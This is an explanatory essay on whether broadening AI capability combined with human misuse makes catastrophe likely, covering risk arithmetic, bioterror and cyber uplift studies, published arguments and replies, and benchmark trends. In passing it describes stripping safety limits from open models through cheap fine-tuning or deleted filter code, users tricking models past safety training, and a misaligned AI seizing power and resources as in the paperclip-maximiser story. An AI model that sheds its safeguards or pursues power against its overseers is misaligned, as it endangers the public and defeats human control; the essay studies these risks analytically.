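# Is rising AI generality plus human misuse enough to establish catastrophic risk?

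## The argument and the step it leaves open

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers built each system for one job: a program that played chess could not also translate a letter. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and can do many jobs, so that the same model will translate the letter, write software and explain a laboratory method. Many researchers, and several of the companies that build these models, think that AI could one day contribute to a catastrophe. Their reasons differ. One of the shortest involves no machine with aims of its own, only a trend in the technology and a familiar fact about people:

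1. AI systems will go on doing a wider range of tasks.
2. Some people use any powerful tool to do harm.
3. So catastrophe is a serious concern.

In the generality-and-misuse argument, *generality* is the range of different tasks a single AI system can do well, not how well it does any one of them. *Misuse* means that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm or take power illegitimately. A *catastrophe* here is an event that kills or disempowers people on a very large scale.

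Few people would dispute the second premise. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think it "plausible if not overwhelmingly likely" that some users of advanced AI will have nefarious purposes. They ask separately whether those users are likely to cause a catastrophe. That question remains open, because neither premise is about how much damage misuse would do.

Misuse is only one way for AI to do harm. A criminal who has a model write malware is misusing it. If the system itself pursues something that neither its developers nor its users intended, the problem is *misalignment*. And if an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it had no information that the line needed repair, that is an *accident*: harm from error or negligence, which nobody intended. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a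 Google DeepMind paper, draw similar lines by asking which actor, if any, has bad intent. They do so because the remedies differ: a developer can shut a hostile user out, but a hostile system is already inside. (They add a fourth group, structural risks, in which many parties' incentives produce a harm that no single one of them caused, and they warn that real cases will mix the groups.)

Their definition of misuse covers only users who act against the developer's wishes, so it excludes a company that turns its own system on the public. The definition in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is broader in this respect, covering any intentional use of AI for harmful ends, including by developers and governments.

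The better-known argument for worrying about AI is that a capable enough system with misaligned goals would have reason to take power and resources from humanity, since these help with almost any goal. The generality-and-misuse argument assumes instead that a person has the bad goal, so it applies even to a system that does exactly what its user wants.

### Three things "a serious concern" could mean

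The conclusion is vague as it stands. It could mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

- The matter deserves attention: someone should study the risk and prepare for it.
- Catastrophe is fairly likely.
- Existential catastrophe is fairly likely, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

"Fairly likely" has no agreed threshold, so here it means at least a one-in-ten chance over the next few decades. The gap between catastrophe and existential catastrophe is also wide. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reserves "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be among the worst events in history, but humanity would recover from it.

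A small probability can be enough to justify attention if the possible loss is large, because the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. One chance in a thousand of ten million deaths is an expected loss of ten thousand lives. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that if AI systems taught laboratory skills and helped to plan attacks, each up to a level he specifies, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Even at the higher estimate, there is about a 99% chance that no such epidemic starts in a given year. But the increase amounts to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, and most governments would spend a good deal to prevent those.

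Developers also have a reason to start early, since waiting for proof would mean waiting until severe harm occurs. They have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause such harm, a difficulty that Shah and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma".

Critics of such reasoning reply that it would justify concern about every technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The premises stay true if "chemistry" replaces "AI", since chemists keep making a wider range of compounds and some people use chemistry to kill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* records the same complaint about "better safe than sorry" rules in general, which critics have called paralysing and unscientific. In its most extreme form, such a rule requires acting on any catastrophe that one cannot rule out. It then has the same problem as Pascal's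 wager, the argument that an eternal reward makes belief in God a good bet at any odds. Many religions promise bliss to believers and punishment to everyone else, as the forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out, so the wager cannot show which one to join. Likewise, for each disaster that might follow from building a technology, one can imagine another that might follow from not building it.

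The objection is a strong argument against burdensome remedies but a much weaker one against giving the risk attention. States already give chemistry attention by inspecting plants and controlling the export of precursors. But anyone who wants to restrict AI more tightly than chemistry must make a claim about AI in particular, and must estimate how likely the harm is rather than show only that it is possible. Anderljung and Hazell accept a similar burden. They hold that restrictions on what AI can do, or on who may use it, will often reduce good uses more than bad ones, and they defend such restrictions only where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted way to intervene exists.

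### An important technology may offer nothing to push on

Even if AI will matter enormously, it remains an open question whether anyone can usefully affect it today. Garfinkel (2018) made this point in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. Electricity, steel and the steam engine changed the world, he observed, yet it is hard to name anything an individual could have done early in their development that would have had lasting and foreseeably good results. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people living now would have had little idea where to begin. Such a person needs what Garfinkel calls *leverage*. Leverage may require that a technology be important, but it also requires an outcome that could go either way and will then last, in a direction one can foresee.

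Garfinkel then turned to more concrete worries about AI, including small groups gaining the means to do great damage and war between great powers. He judged many of these worries plausible and badly under-researched. He was "fairly optimistic" about work on AI safety and governance, partly because no other cause offered certainty either and partly because, by his count, fewer than a hundred people were then working on its very long-term side. He also set a demanding standard, looking for effects that last for generations, so even a mid-sized war might not count. A health ministry that wants to prevent an epidemic in the next ten years can use a much lower standard.

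Part of the difficulty is that the short argument contains so little detail. Clarke's 2021 post *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* distinguishes two ways of making the case ("longtermist" refers to the view that effects on future generations matter most). A general argument says that transformative AI may well arrive this century and that, if it does, shaping it is among the best chances to improve the future. A specific argument describes a full path from the technology to the loss. Clarke thought the strongest available case was fairly general, because an argument with fewer details can be wrong in fewer ways.

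But it gives little guidance. One reader of the post imagined a researcher who persuades a friend that AI will be hugely important, and then sets him to work on training systems from human feedback. Nothing the friend was persuaded of singles out human feedback, so given his own beliefs, he should perhaps have campaigned against military AI instead. The generality-and-misuse argument falls between Clarke's two extremes. It specifies who causes the harm, a human being with bad intentions, but not the weapon, the victim or the point at which someone might have stopped the attack.

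### The arithmetic of near-certain premises

A little probability theory shows how much the missing detail matters. Write G for "AI becomes highly general", M for "some people misuse it" and C for "catastrophe", all within some fixed period. Then

P(C) ≥ P(G and M) × P(C given G and M).

The sign is "at least" because a catastrophe could also happen if G or M is false. The last factor, the *linking probability*, is the probability of catastrophe given that AI is highly general and some people misuse it.

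Suppose that each of the two premises has a probability of 0.99. Both then hold with probability at least 0.98, whether or not they are connected. The linking probability is the chance of catastrophe if both hold. Multiplying 0.98 by a linking probability of 0.001 gives about 0.1%, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives about 29%, even though the premises are the same in both cases. A 0.1% risk might justify a research programme, while a 29% risk would make AI one of the most dangerous things people have ever built.

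Further evidence that AI will become more general and that criminals exist would hardly strengthen the argument. Even if both premises were certain, the larger figure would rise only from 29.4% to 30%.

The length of the period also matters, and people who argue about AI risk often leave it out. A constant yearly risk of 1.0%, with each year independent of the last, would add up to about 26% over thirty years, and a yearly risk of 0.15% would add up to a little over 4%. Two people can therefore agree on the annual figure and still disagree about whether catastrophe is "fairly likely", because one is thinking about next year and the other about a working lifetime.

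### What has to happen in between

For misuse to end in catastrophe, six things have to happen:

1. The system passes a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which it makes a specified kind of harm feasible.
2. Someone who wants that harm gets access to the system.
3. They try.
4. They succeed in carrying out the attack.
5. Defences fail to stop or contain it.
6. The damage is catastrophic.

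If each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the probability of the whole path is the product of the six, so small disagreements about each step compound. Someone who thinks each step will probably happen, and gives each a probability of 0.82, gets about 0.3 for the whole path. Someone who thinks each step probably won't happen, and gives each 0.32, gets about 0.001, which is roughly 300 times lower.

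Generality alone does not establish the first step. A system might do ten thousand tasks passably and still fall short at the one an attacker needs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung close this gap by defining artificial general intelligence as surpassing humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, which implies that it can do whatever skilled human groups can do, including mass harm. That is a much stronger assumption than a widening range of tasks. The measure that matters in practice is *uplift*, which is how much a system raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that repeats information already available in a library provides very little uplift.

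Access depends on how developers release their models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It loses most of that control if it releases an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and alter. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a few lines of code.

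The people who want to do harm and the people who are able to may barely overlap, so the second premise may not supply the third step, trying, as it seems to. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and the technology. Righetti's model has a weaker relation. In it, AI assistance multiplies the number of people able to engineer a virus by eleven, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly risk rises sevenfold. Most of the newcomers lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and he judges such people at most a fifth as likely to make an attempt in a given year as those who have one. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected an even weaker relation. If a future trial found that AI raised novices' laboratory skill fivefold,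 they would expect large human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely. Both of these weaker relations are judgements rather than observations.

Success usually takes more than information. A design for a new toxin is harmless until someone obtains the ingredients, makes the substance and spreads it. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls on chemical weapons work largely by restricting the ingredients. The physical barrier may weaken if AI systems gain more *agency*, the capacity to plan and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that automated laboratories and automated DNA synthesis will turn some physical obstacles into information problems that AI can help solve.

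Defenders have AI too. The *offence-defence balance* is whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders, and it probably differs from field to field. A model that can help a thief find a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner find it first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that in biology the attacker has the advantage, because a pathogen can spread around the world before an effective defence is ready. Even then, the outbreak might not be a catastrophe, and most catastrophes would fall far short of extinction.

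Multiplying six numbers can give an answer that is too small. If an attacker can choose among several routes at some step, the step fails only when every route fails. Three independent routes that each work one time in five give a combined chance of about 49%, so an estimate of 20% would be too low by more than half. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes this point about acquiring and delivering a biological weapon. Repeated attempts have the same effect. If a hundred people independently try an attack that has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly one in ten.

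For this reason, careful risk models include the number of attackers and the number of attempts as separate factors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the probability of success and the damage done. They call capability tests "an imperfect proxy" for risk because a test score leaves out who attacks, whom they attack and what happens next. They estimate that the AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor accounted for the rise. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

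In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about the link in the case of epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the results. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

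These figures are close to Righetti's own, but he co-wrote both studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent researchers. The figures are also conditional judgements about one kind of attack, and leave out cyberattacks, seizures of power and weapons nobody has thought of yet. A threshold of 100,000 deaths is low for a catastrophe.

The survey does bear on Garfinkel's doubt about leverage. Asked to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if models were protected against users who trick them into ignoring their safety training and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, the linking probability depends heavily on what companies and legislatures do, and some of the measures for this route are already known.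 The numbers are uncertain, however. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly risk with AI assistance is 0.15% to about 13%. The lower bound equals his central estimate for a world without such assistance, while at the upper bound an epidemic would be more likely than not within six years.

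## Published versions of the argument and the replies to them

Several writers have published the generality-and-misuse argument, or something close to it, usually in a blog post or a talk. The versions look alike but rely on different premises, so a reply that refutes one version may not affect another. One premise is about which danger arrives first, and another is about whether a cheap way to kill nearly everyone is physically possible.

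### Misuse before misalignment

The forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* (2022) argues that people will use a very capable AI system for harm before a stronger one exists that could go wrong by itself. Its author expects AI to improve in steps, so a system that falls a little short of superhuman will come before a superhuman one. The author also expects each new system to start with a single research group and soon reach everyone else.

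Image generators are the precedent. DALL-E had limits that blocked pornography and pictures of famous people. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model, came out without those limits, and both were among the first things people made with it.

This is decent evidence about two of the steps between misuse and catastrophe, whether people can get the technology and whether they will try to misuse it. The technology spread quickly, and some people immediately did what the first developer had forbidden. But it is not evidence about severity, because killing a hundred thousand people takes a different kind of capability than faking a photograph that ruins someone's life.

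The author also makes a point about probabilities. The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, had assumed a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AI, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. Humanity can only lose control of the stronger system if it has first survived misuse of the weaker one. So, on the author's reading, the 15% already takes that survival for granted, and the true figure is

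P(loss-of-control catastrophe) = P(humanity survives misuse) × 15%.

The size of this effect depends on the first factor, the chance that humanity survives misuse. If that chance is 99%, the risk from misalignment falls only from 15% to 14.85%. In the comments, the author puts it "well below 5%". Misuse alone would bring it that low only if it had a more than two-in-three chance of ruining humanity first. The author also argues that measures against misuse might help with misalignment, or that the difficulty of preventing misuse might slow AI research. Those are reasons to worry less about misalignment, but they don't make misuse any more dangerous.

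One commenter agreed that people will certainly abuse AI that isn't quite superintelligent, but argued that this abuse "has to be xrisk-level" (existential in scale) to stop humanity from ever facing misalignment, and didn't expect it to be. The author replied that someone could order each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, which would surely go wrong earlier than harmless instructions would. The commenter answered that it probably would, but only slightly earlier, because a model able to carry out the order would arrive at almost the same time as ordinary misalignment risk, so solving this problem would gain little time. The exchange makes it plausible that misuse would cause small harms before misalignment does, but doubtful that it would cause existential ones first.

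Another commenter disputed the claim that solving misuse would nearly solve misalignment too. The commenter argued that to stop an AI from doing harm at a cunning adversary's command, its developers must be able to control it no matter who gives the orders, which is the alignment problem itself, and must also keep bad people from giving orders. The author accepted this for an AGI that appeared all at once, but maintained that in practice the harm from bad users would come sooner.

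### When people supply the wish

A second version of the argument applies even if no AI system would ever want to hurt anyone. Suppose a system could work out how to kill everyone and would help anyone who asked. Its own goals would hardly matter, because some people, including members of a few doomsday cults, do want to kill everyone.

The argument assumes that intelligence alone can produce the means to cause a catastrophe. Someone can accept the reasoning and still doubt that AI will ever have such power, because knowledge and fast thinking may give only a modest advantage in the physical world. The argument shows only that if intelligence alone can produce such means, the danger remains even when the AI has no goals.

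The best reply is that society already knows how to handle things that are dangerous only when people misuse them. It locks them up and vets the people who may use them. That would not work on a system with aims of its own, because controlling who uses the system would not stop it from acting on those aims. So agency still matters to the argument, since it determines which remedies could work.

Vetting people for bad intentions, however, would not stop those who are reckless but not malicious. If a button granted a person's deepest wish but carried a 0.01% chance of human extinction, many ordinary people might press it, particularly if the risk were remote and hard to see. If ten thousand people did so, and each press carried an independent risk, the chance of extinction would be about 63%. The result would be an accident, so this risk does not depend on the premise that some people want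 to do harm.

### A recipe for ruin

Nielsen (2025) says in *ASI existential risk*, the text of a talk, that a lock would not hold for long anyway. He uses ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He assumes that someone has built ASI, which is a much stronger assumption than rising generality.

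His central claim is that a deep understanding of nature is both useful and dangerous. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. A system that is very good at finding helpful truths will also find closely related harmful ones.

Nielsen illustrates this with a cultist who asks an ASI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. Some AIs would refuse, but he expects armed forces and many open-source developers to want models without such limits. Removing the limits is also cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. To the objection that such a virus may be impossible, he replies that each trait occurs in some known virus, and that researchers once accidentally engineered a mousepox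 strain that killed every vaccinated mouse. It is less clear whether one human virus could combine all the traits, and Nielsen claims only "a considerable chance". To the objection that nobody wants the world to end, he replies with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted.

The scenario raises the more general question of whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nielsen equates the claim that there is one with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is about nature and technology rather than AI. AI matters because it might quickly find a recipe that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or would never have found, and because it would reduce the skill and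 money needed to follow it.

If the hypothesis is true, it fills most of the gaps in the short argument. With a recipe that works and that nobody can defend against, the last three steps (carrying out the attack, getting past defences and doing catastrophic damage) become nearly automatic. The linking probability then depends mainly on whether AI finds the recipe and how many people get it. If the hypothesis is false, all three steps remain obstacles. Nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, and Nielsen says that no such recipe is known today.

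He adds two candidates to the engineered virus. The first is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. The second is a nuclear weapon simple enough to make at home. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, believed that a very simple design existed. Home-made bombs would not end humanity on their own, but the world might well stumble into a major nuclear war if thousands of rogue actors had them.

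Mirror bacteria and home-made nuclear bombs also count somewhat against Nielsen's argument. Many of the scientists interested in mirror life publicly abandoned the work and explained the danger before anyone had made such an organism. Taylor's remarks about the bomb prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs, but as far as Nielsen knows nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Nielsen could fairly answer that the first barrier depends on a scarcity of experts and the second on a scarcity of material, and that ASI might remove both.

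Nielsen thinks the strongest reply to the argument is that institutions adapt. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, require companies to screen orders for genetic sequences, and use the police and intelligence agencies, with AI to help them. He says that for every failure such as leaded petrol, there are thousands of technologies whose early problems institutions largely overcame, and he expects the same approach to work well for AI in the short term. But he objects that this requires capabilities to grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. As a warning, he cites Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Some forms of attack also have no matching defence.

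Leahy's mistake shows that a confident expert can be wrong about a new weapon, but it isn't evidence of how often new technologies develop faster than institutions can adapt, or of whether ASI would arrive suddenly. In a postscript, Nielsen raises another good point for the sceptic. Someone in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would have expected widespread ruin, yet people developed the rule of law and the separation of powers. He answers that it would be foolish to assume governance will improve fast enough this time. He may be right, but the dispute is about how fast governance improves relative to destructive power, and neither side has measured this.

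He objects when people summarise his view as "misuse, not agentic ASI". A recipe for ruin would be just as dangerous if an AI that had escaped control had it, so he thinks the main danger is the power itself, not who holds it. He therefore concludes, unusually, that alignment research that makes AI more controllable may increase the risk by making AI easier to sell. Training on human feedback, for example, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success helped start the race towards ASI.

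### People as the planners

Another version of the argument does not assume superintelligence, which is a strong assumption. The usual story about misaligned AI involves a system that excels at tasks that bring power, such as science and engineering, makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power would serve those plans. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which realises that people contain usable matter and turns them into paperclips along with everything else.

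A system without the second and third properties can still organise production better than any engineer, but it makes no long-term plans and has no concept of power. A person who wants power supplies what it lacks. She breaks her scheme into tasks the system can do, decides when to act and when to wait, hides the operation from the authorities and runs more copies as the scheme succeeds. Nearly everyone else ends up dead or powerless, as in the original story. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a modest real example of this division of labour, because people spent years planning the attack and the software had no aims of its own.

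One objection is that this version still involves the dangerous agent of the usual argument, because a person and a machine together can plan and understand power. Defenders of this version answer that it matters whether the person or the machine does the planning. The police can arrest a person, the instructions and results she exchanges with her machines leave traces, and she can direct only so many machines at once, whereas systems that plan for themselves have no such limit.

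These differences are real, but they all make human-directed AI easier to stop than AI that plans for itself, and the last one also limits the damage. If people can supply the agency, catastrophe becomes possible with less advanced AI, and so perhaps sooner, but this doesn't show that catastrophe is likely.

The other main objection is that all this is true of any technology with both good and bad uses. Defenders reply that AI keeps improving, costs almost nothing to copy, and is unusually broad, since one system might help with hacking, propaganda and laboratory work. This breadth matters to the argument because a general system may help an attacker with several steps, while a narrow tool helps with one. But an attacker who gets excellent help with five steps out of six can still fail at the sixth.

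*Set Sail For Fail?* also tries to use as few premises as possible, but it reverses the division of labour. In its scenarios, a person supplies only the goal of making Earth uninhabitable, and the AI does all the planning. The author rules out elements that many readers dismiss as science fiction, such as self-replicating nanotechnology and runaway self-improvement, and leaves the AI with speed, memory and better strategy. How dangerous the AI would be depends on its surroundings. It could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon rainforest, but far more in a society where anyone can rent computers almost anonymously and people deal with each other through screens. The author concludes that society could become harder to attack, and that this might be easier than alignment. But the scenarios require the AI to be a full agent, so anyone who doubts that such agents will exist can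 reject the scenarios, however many malicious people there are.

### Doing without the villain

Alex Flint's *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) makes a case for existential risk from AI that assumes neither malicious users nor AIs with goals. Every powerful system people have built so far, from the courts to Google's search engine, uses human beings as working parts. Nobody can improve human minds by trial and error the way engineers improve aeroplanes, so some parts of these systems stay much the same. AI may lead to powerful systems without human parts, and people could then keep improving every part. Human power would grow quickly, over years or decades. Growth in human power has brought more existential risk over the past few thousand years, so by default one should expect it to do so again.

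Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. This would probably go badly even if the teenager meant no harm. A later review of Flint's post describes the worry as people quickly gaining power and "misusing" it, but "misusing" here covers foolishness as well as deliberate harm.

The weak part of the argument is its historical evidence, which is a single trend on one planet. Flint admits that rapid growth in power has reduced the risk in some times and places. Such a record can support a presumption, but it isn't enough to estimate how large the risk is. Flint claims little more than a presumption, though. The short argument might be taken to reach any of three conclusions, and the reasoning supports the most modest one, that AI deserves attention, fairly well.

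*The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* argues that nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate change are products of intelligence, and that AI will supply much more intelligence, much faster. Anyone who thinks those are existential risks should therefore think the same of AI. The author concedes that the case fails if AI turns out to favour defence, and that there is some reason to think it will, but replies that nobody can be confident of this. The author adds that human intelligence has already produced an unsatisfactory balance between attack and defence, so people should be careful about scaling intelligence up.

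Given that concession, the whole case depends on the offence-defence balance. Not knowing the balance is a good reason to study it, but it doesn't show that attackers will have the advantage. The case also has no force for people who think nuclear war and climate change could be terrible without ending humanity, because they can accept that AI is like those dangers and conclude that it isn't an existential risk either.

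### Which versions persuade people

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a list compiled for the research group AI Impacts, includes two of the misuse arguments. One, called "catastrophic tools", is close to Nielsen's. The argument is that there seem to be technologies other than AI that would threaten humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will speed up their development and make them available to more people. Grace and Young point out in reply that inventing such a technology doesn't make its use highly likely, and that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

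When *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader dismissed the second of these points as bad criticism, arguing that AI can already predict protein structures and will obviously have uses in bioweapons. This confuses the claim that AI could help make a bioweapon with the claim that the weapon could cause extinction, when it might fall far short of that.

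The "human non-alignment" argument starts from people who get along reasonably well today, such as a Christian and a committed environmentalist. Each might use enormous power to choose a future the other would consider a catastrophe, and AI may give some such people that power. The obvious reply is that the same is true of anything that empowers people.

Grace and Young (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, polled about 570 Americans to find out which arguments persuade the public. Before and after reading one argument, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human affairs getting out of hand: human non-alignment, catastrophic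 tools and events moving too fast for people to control. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next.

That ranking deserves little weight. Grace and Young themselves call the poll "small and scrappy". It split 500 people among eleven texts, so only about 45 read each one. One text was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity, although it did poorly at raising their estimates. In an earlier round, which printed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

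Experts may be less open to the misuse arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, about a tenth of those he invited. About 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and they also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. If the generality-and-misuse argument is right, the first belief doesn't support the second, because people can still use a tool without goals to do terrible harm. Nielsen likewise complains that people who find a rogue AI implausible dismiss existential risk altogether. But the respondents may have considered misuse and judged it unlikely to end in catastrophe. Field's survey can't show whether they did, since none of the nine statements he asked them to rate was about misuse.

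### Misuse as reassurance

In public debate, AI optimists also appeal to misuse in their arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many leading AI figures have appeared, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break down each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, and then to group the lines of reasoning that relied on the same mechanism. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

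Eight speakers on the optimistic side argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from human misuse rather than autonomous AI. Only three on the pessimistic side argued that AI would make destruction cheap and easy enough for malevolent people to cause a catastrophe. That number rises to ten if misuse includes taking power illegitimately, because another seven pessimists warned that states or companies would use AI to control whole populations.

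The optimists are reassured by the machine's lack of will, but their reasoning, like the short argument from human malice to catastrophe, includes no estimate of how much damage a malicious person with a capable tool could do. The speaker counts are very small, and podcast guests are not a sample of experts. The language models seem to have extracted the lines of reasoning faithfully, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. But that check did not cover the later grouping by mechanism, on which the speaker counts depend.

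Koçak and colleagues also looked for the points where opposing arguments first diverge. On existential risk, about 40% of these points concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values. One example compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects countermeasures to emerge, as he thinks they have after every technological breakthrough, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

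## The capability record since 2023: how safe is the extrapolation?

The argument's first premise is a forecast that the range of tasks AI systems can do will keep widening. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. Scores have risen steeply since 2023. Whether that makes the premise near-certain depends on what the benchmarks measure and how much the premise is meant to cover.

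### One score from many tests

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one when both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one when both score 100%. Models reach the top of most benchmarks too quickly for the scores to show a long-run trend.

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a method from educational testing. Suppose some students sit an easy exam, others sit a hard one, and a few sit both. The results of the students who sat both show how much harder the second exam is, so all the students can be placed on one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index describes the same procedure for 41 benchmarks, linked by models tested on several of them.

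In the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, but a model needs about 13 extra points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the scores alone. The method makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date or computing power, so it does not build in an upward trend.

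The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. These are some of the models that held the record:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
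| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and were calculated after a change in statistical method that moved most scores by about a point. Epoch AI had first put Astra at 167. The ranking of the newest models is uncertain, and Bogaart and colleagues give Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The overall rise is clear. In Epoch AI's data from before the change, the 90% interval is 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5.

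### Unfamiliar tasks and long ones

Better scores might partly reflect practice on the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to make practice less useful. The test puts a system in an unfamiliar, game-like environment where it has to work out what to do. People can solve all the environments, but the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

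By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the test's standard interface, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. The 99.9% that OpenAI advertises comes from a different *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task and manages its memory. The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with March, but the 99.9% may matter more for misuse, because an attacker can use whatever harness works best. A standardised test may therefore understate what a determined person could get out of a model.

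METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long they take a person. Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks and then have models attempt the same ones. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours has a two-hour horizon, however quickly it works. METR's table of January 2026 put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. The horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

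The recent values are much less reliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 its set had too few of these for the best models. METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. A correction to its statistics in March had already cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

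In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. As part of these tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

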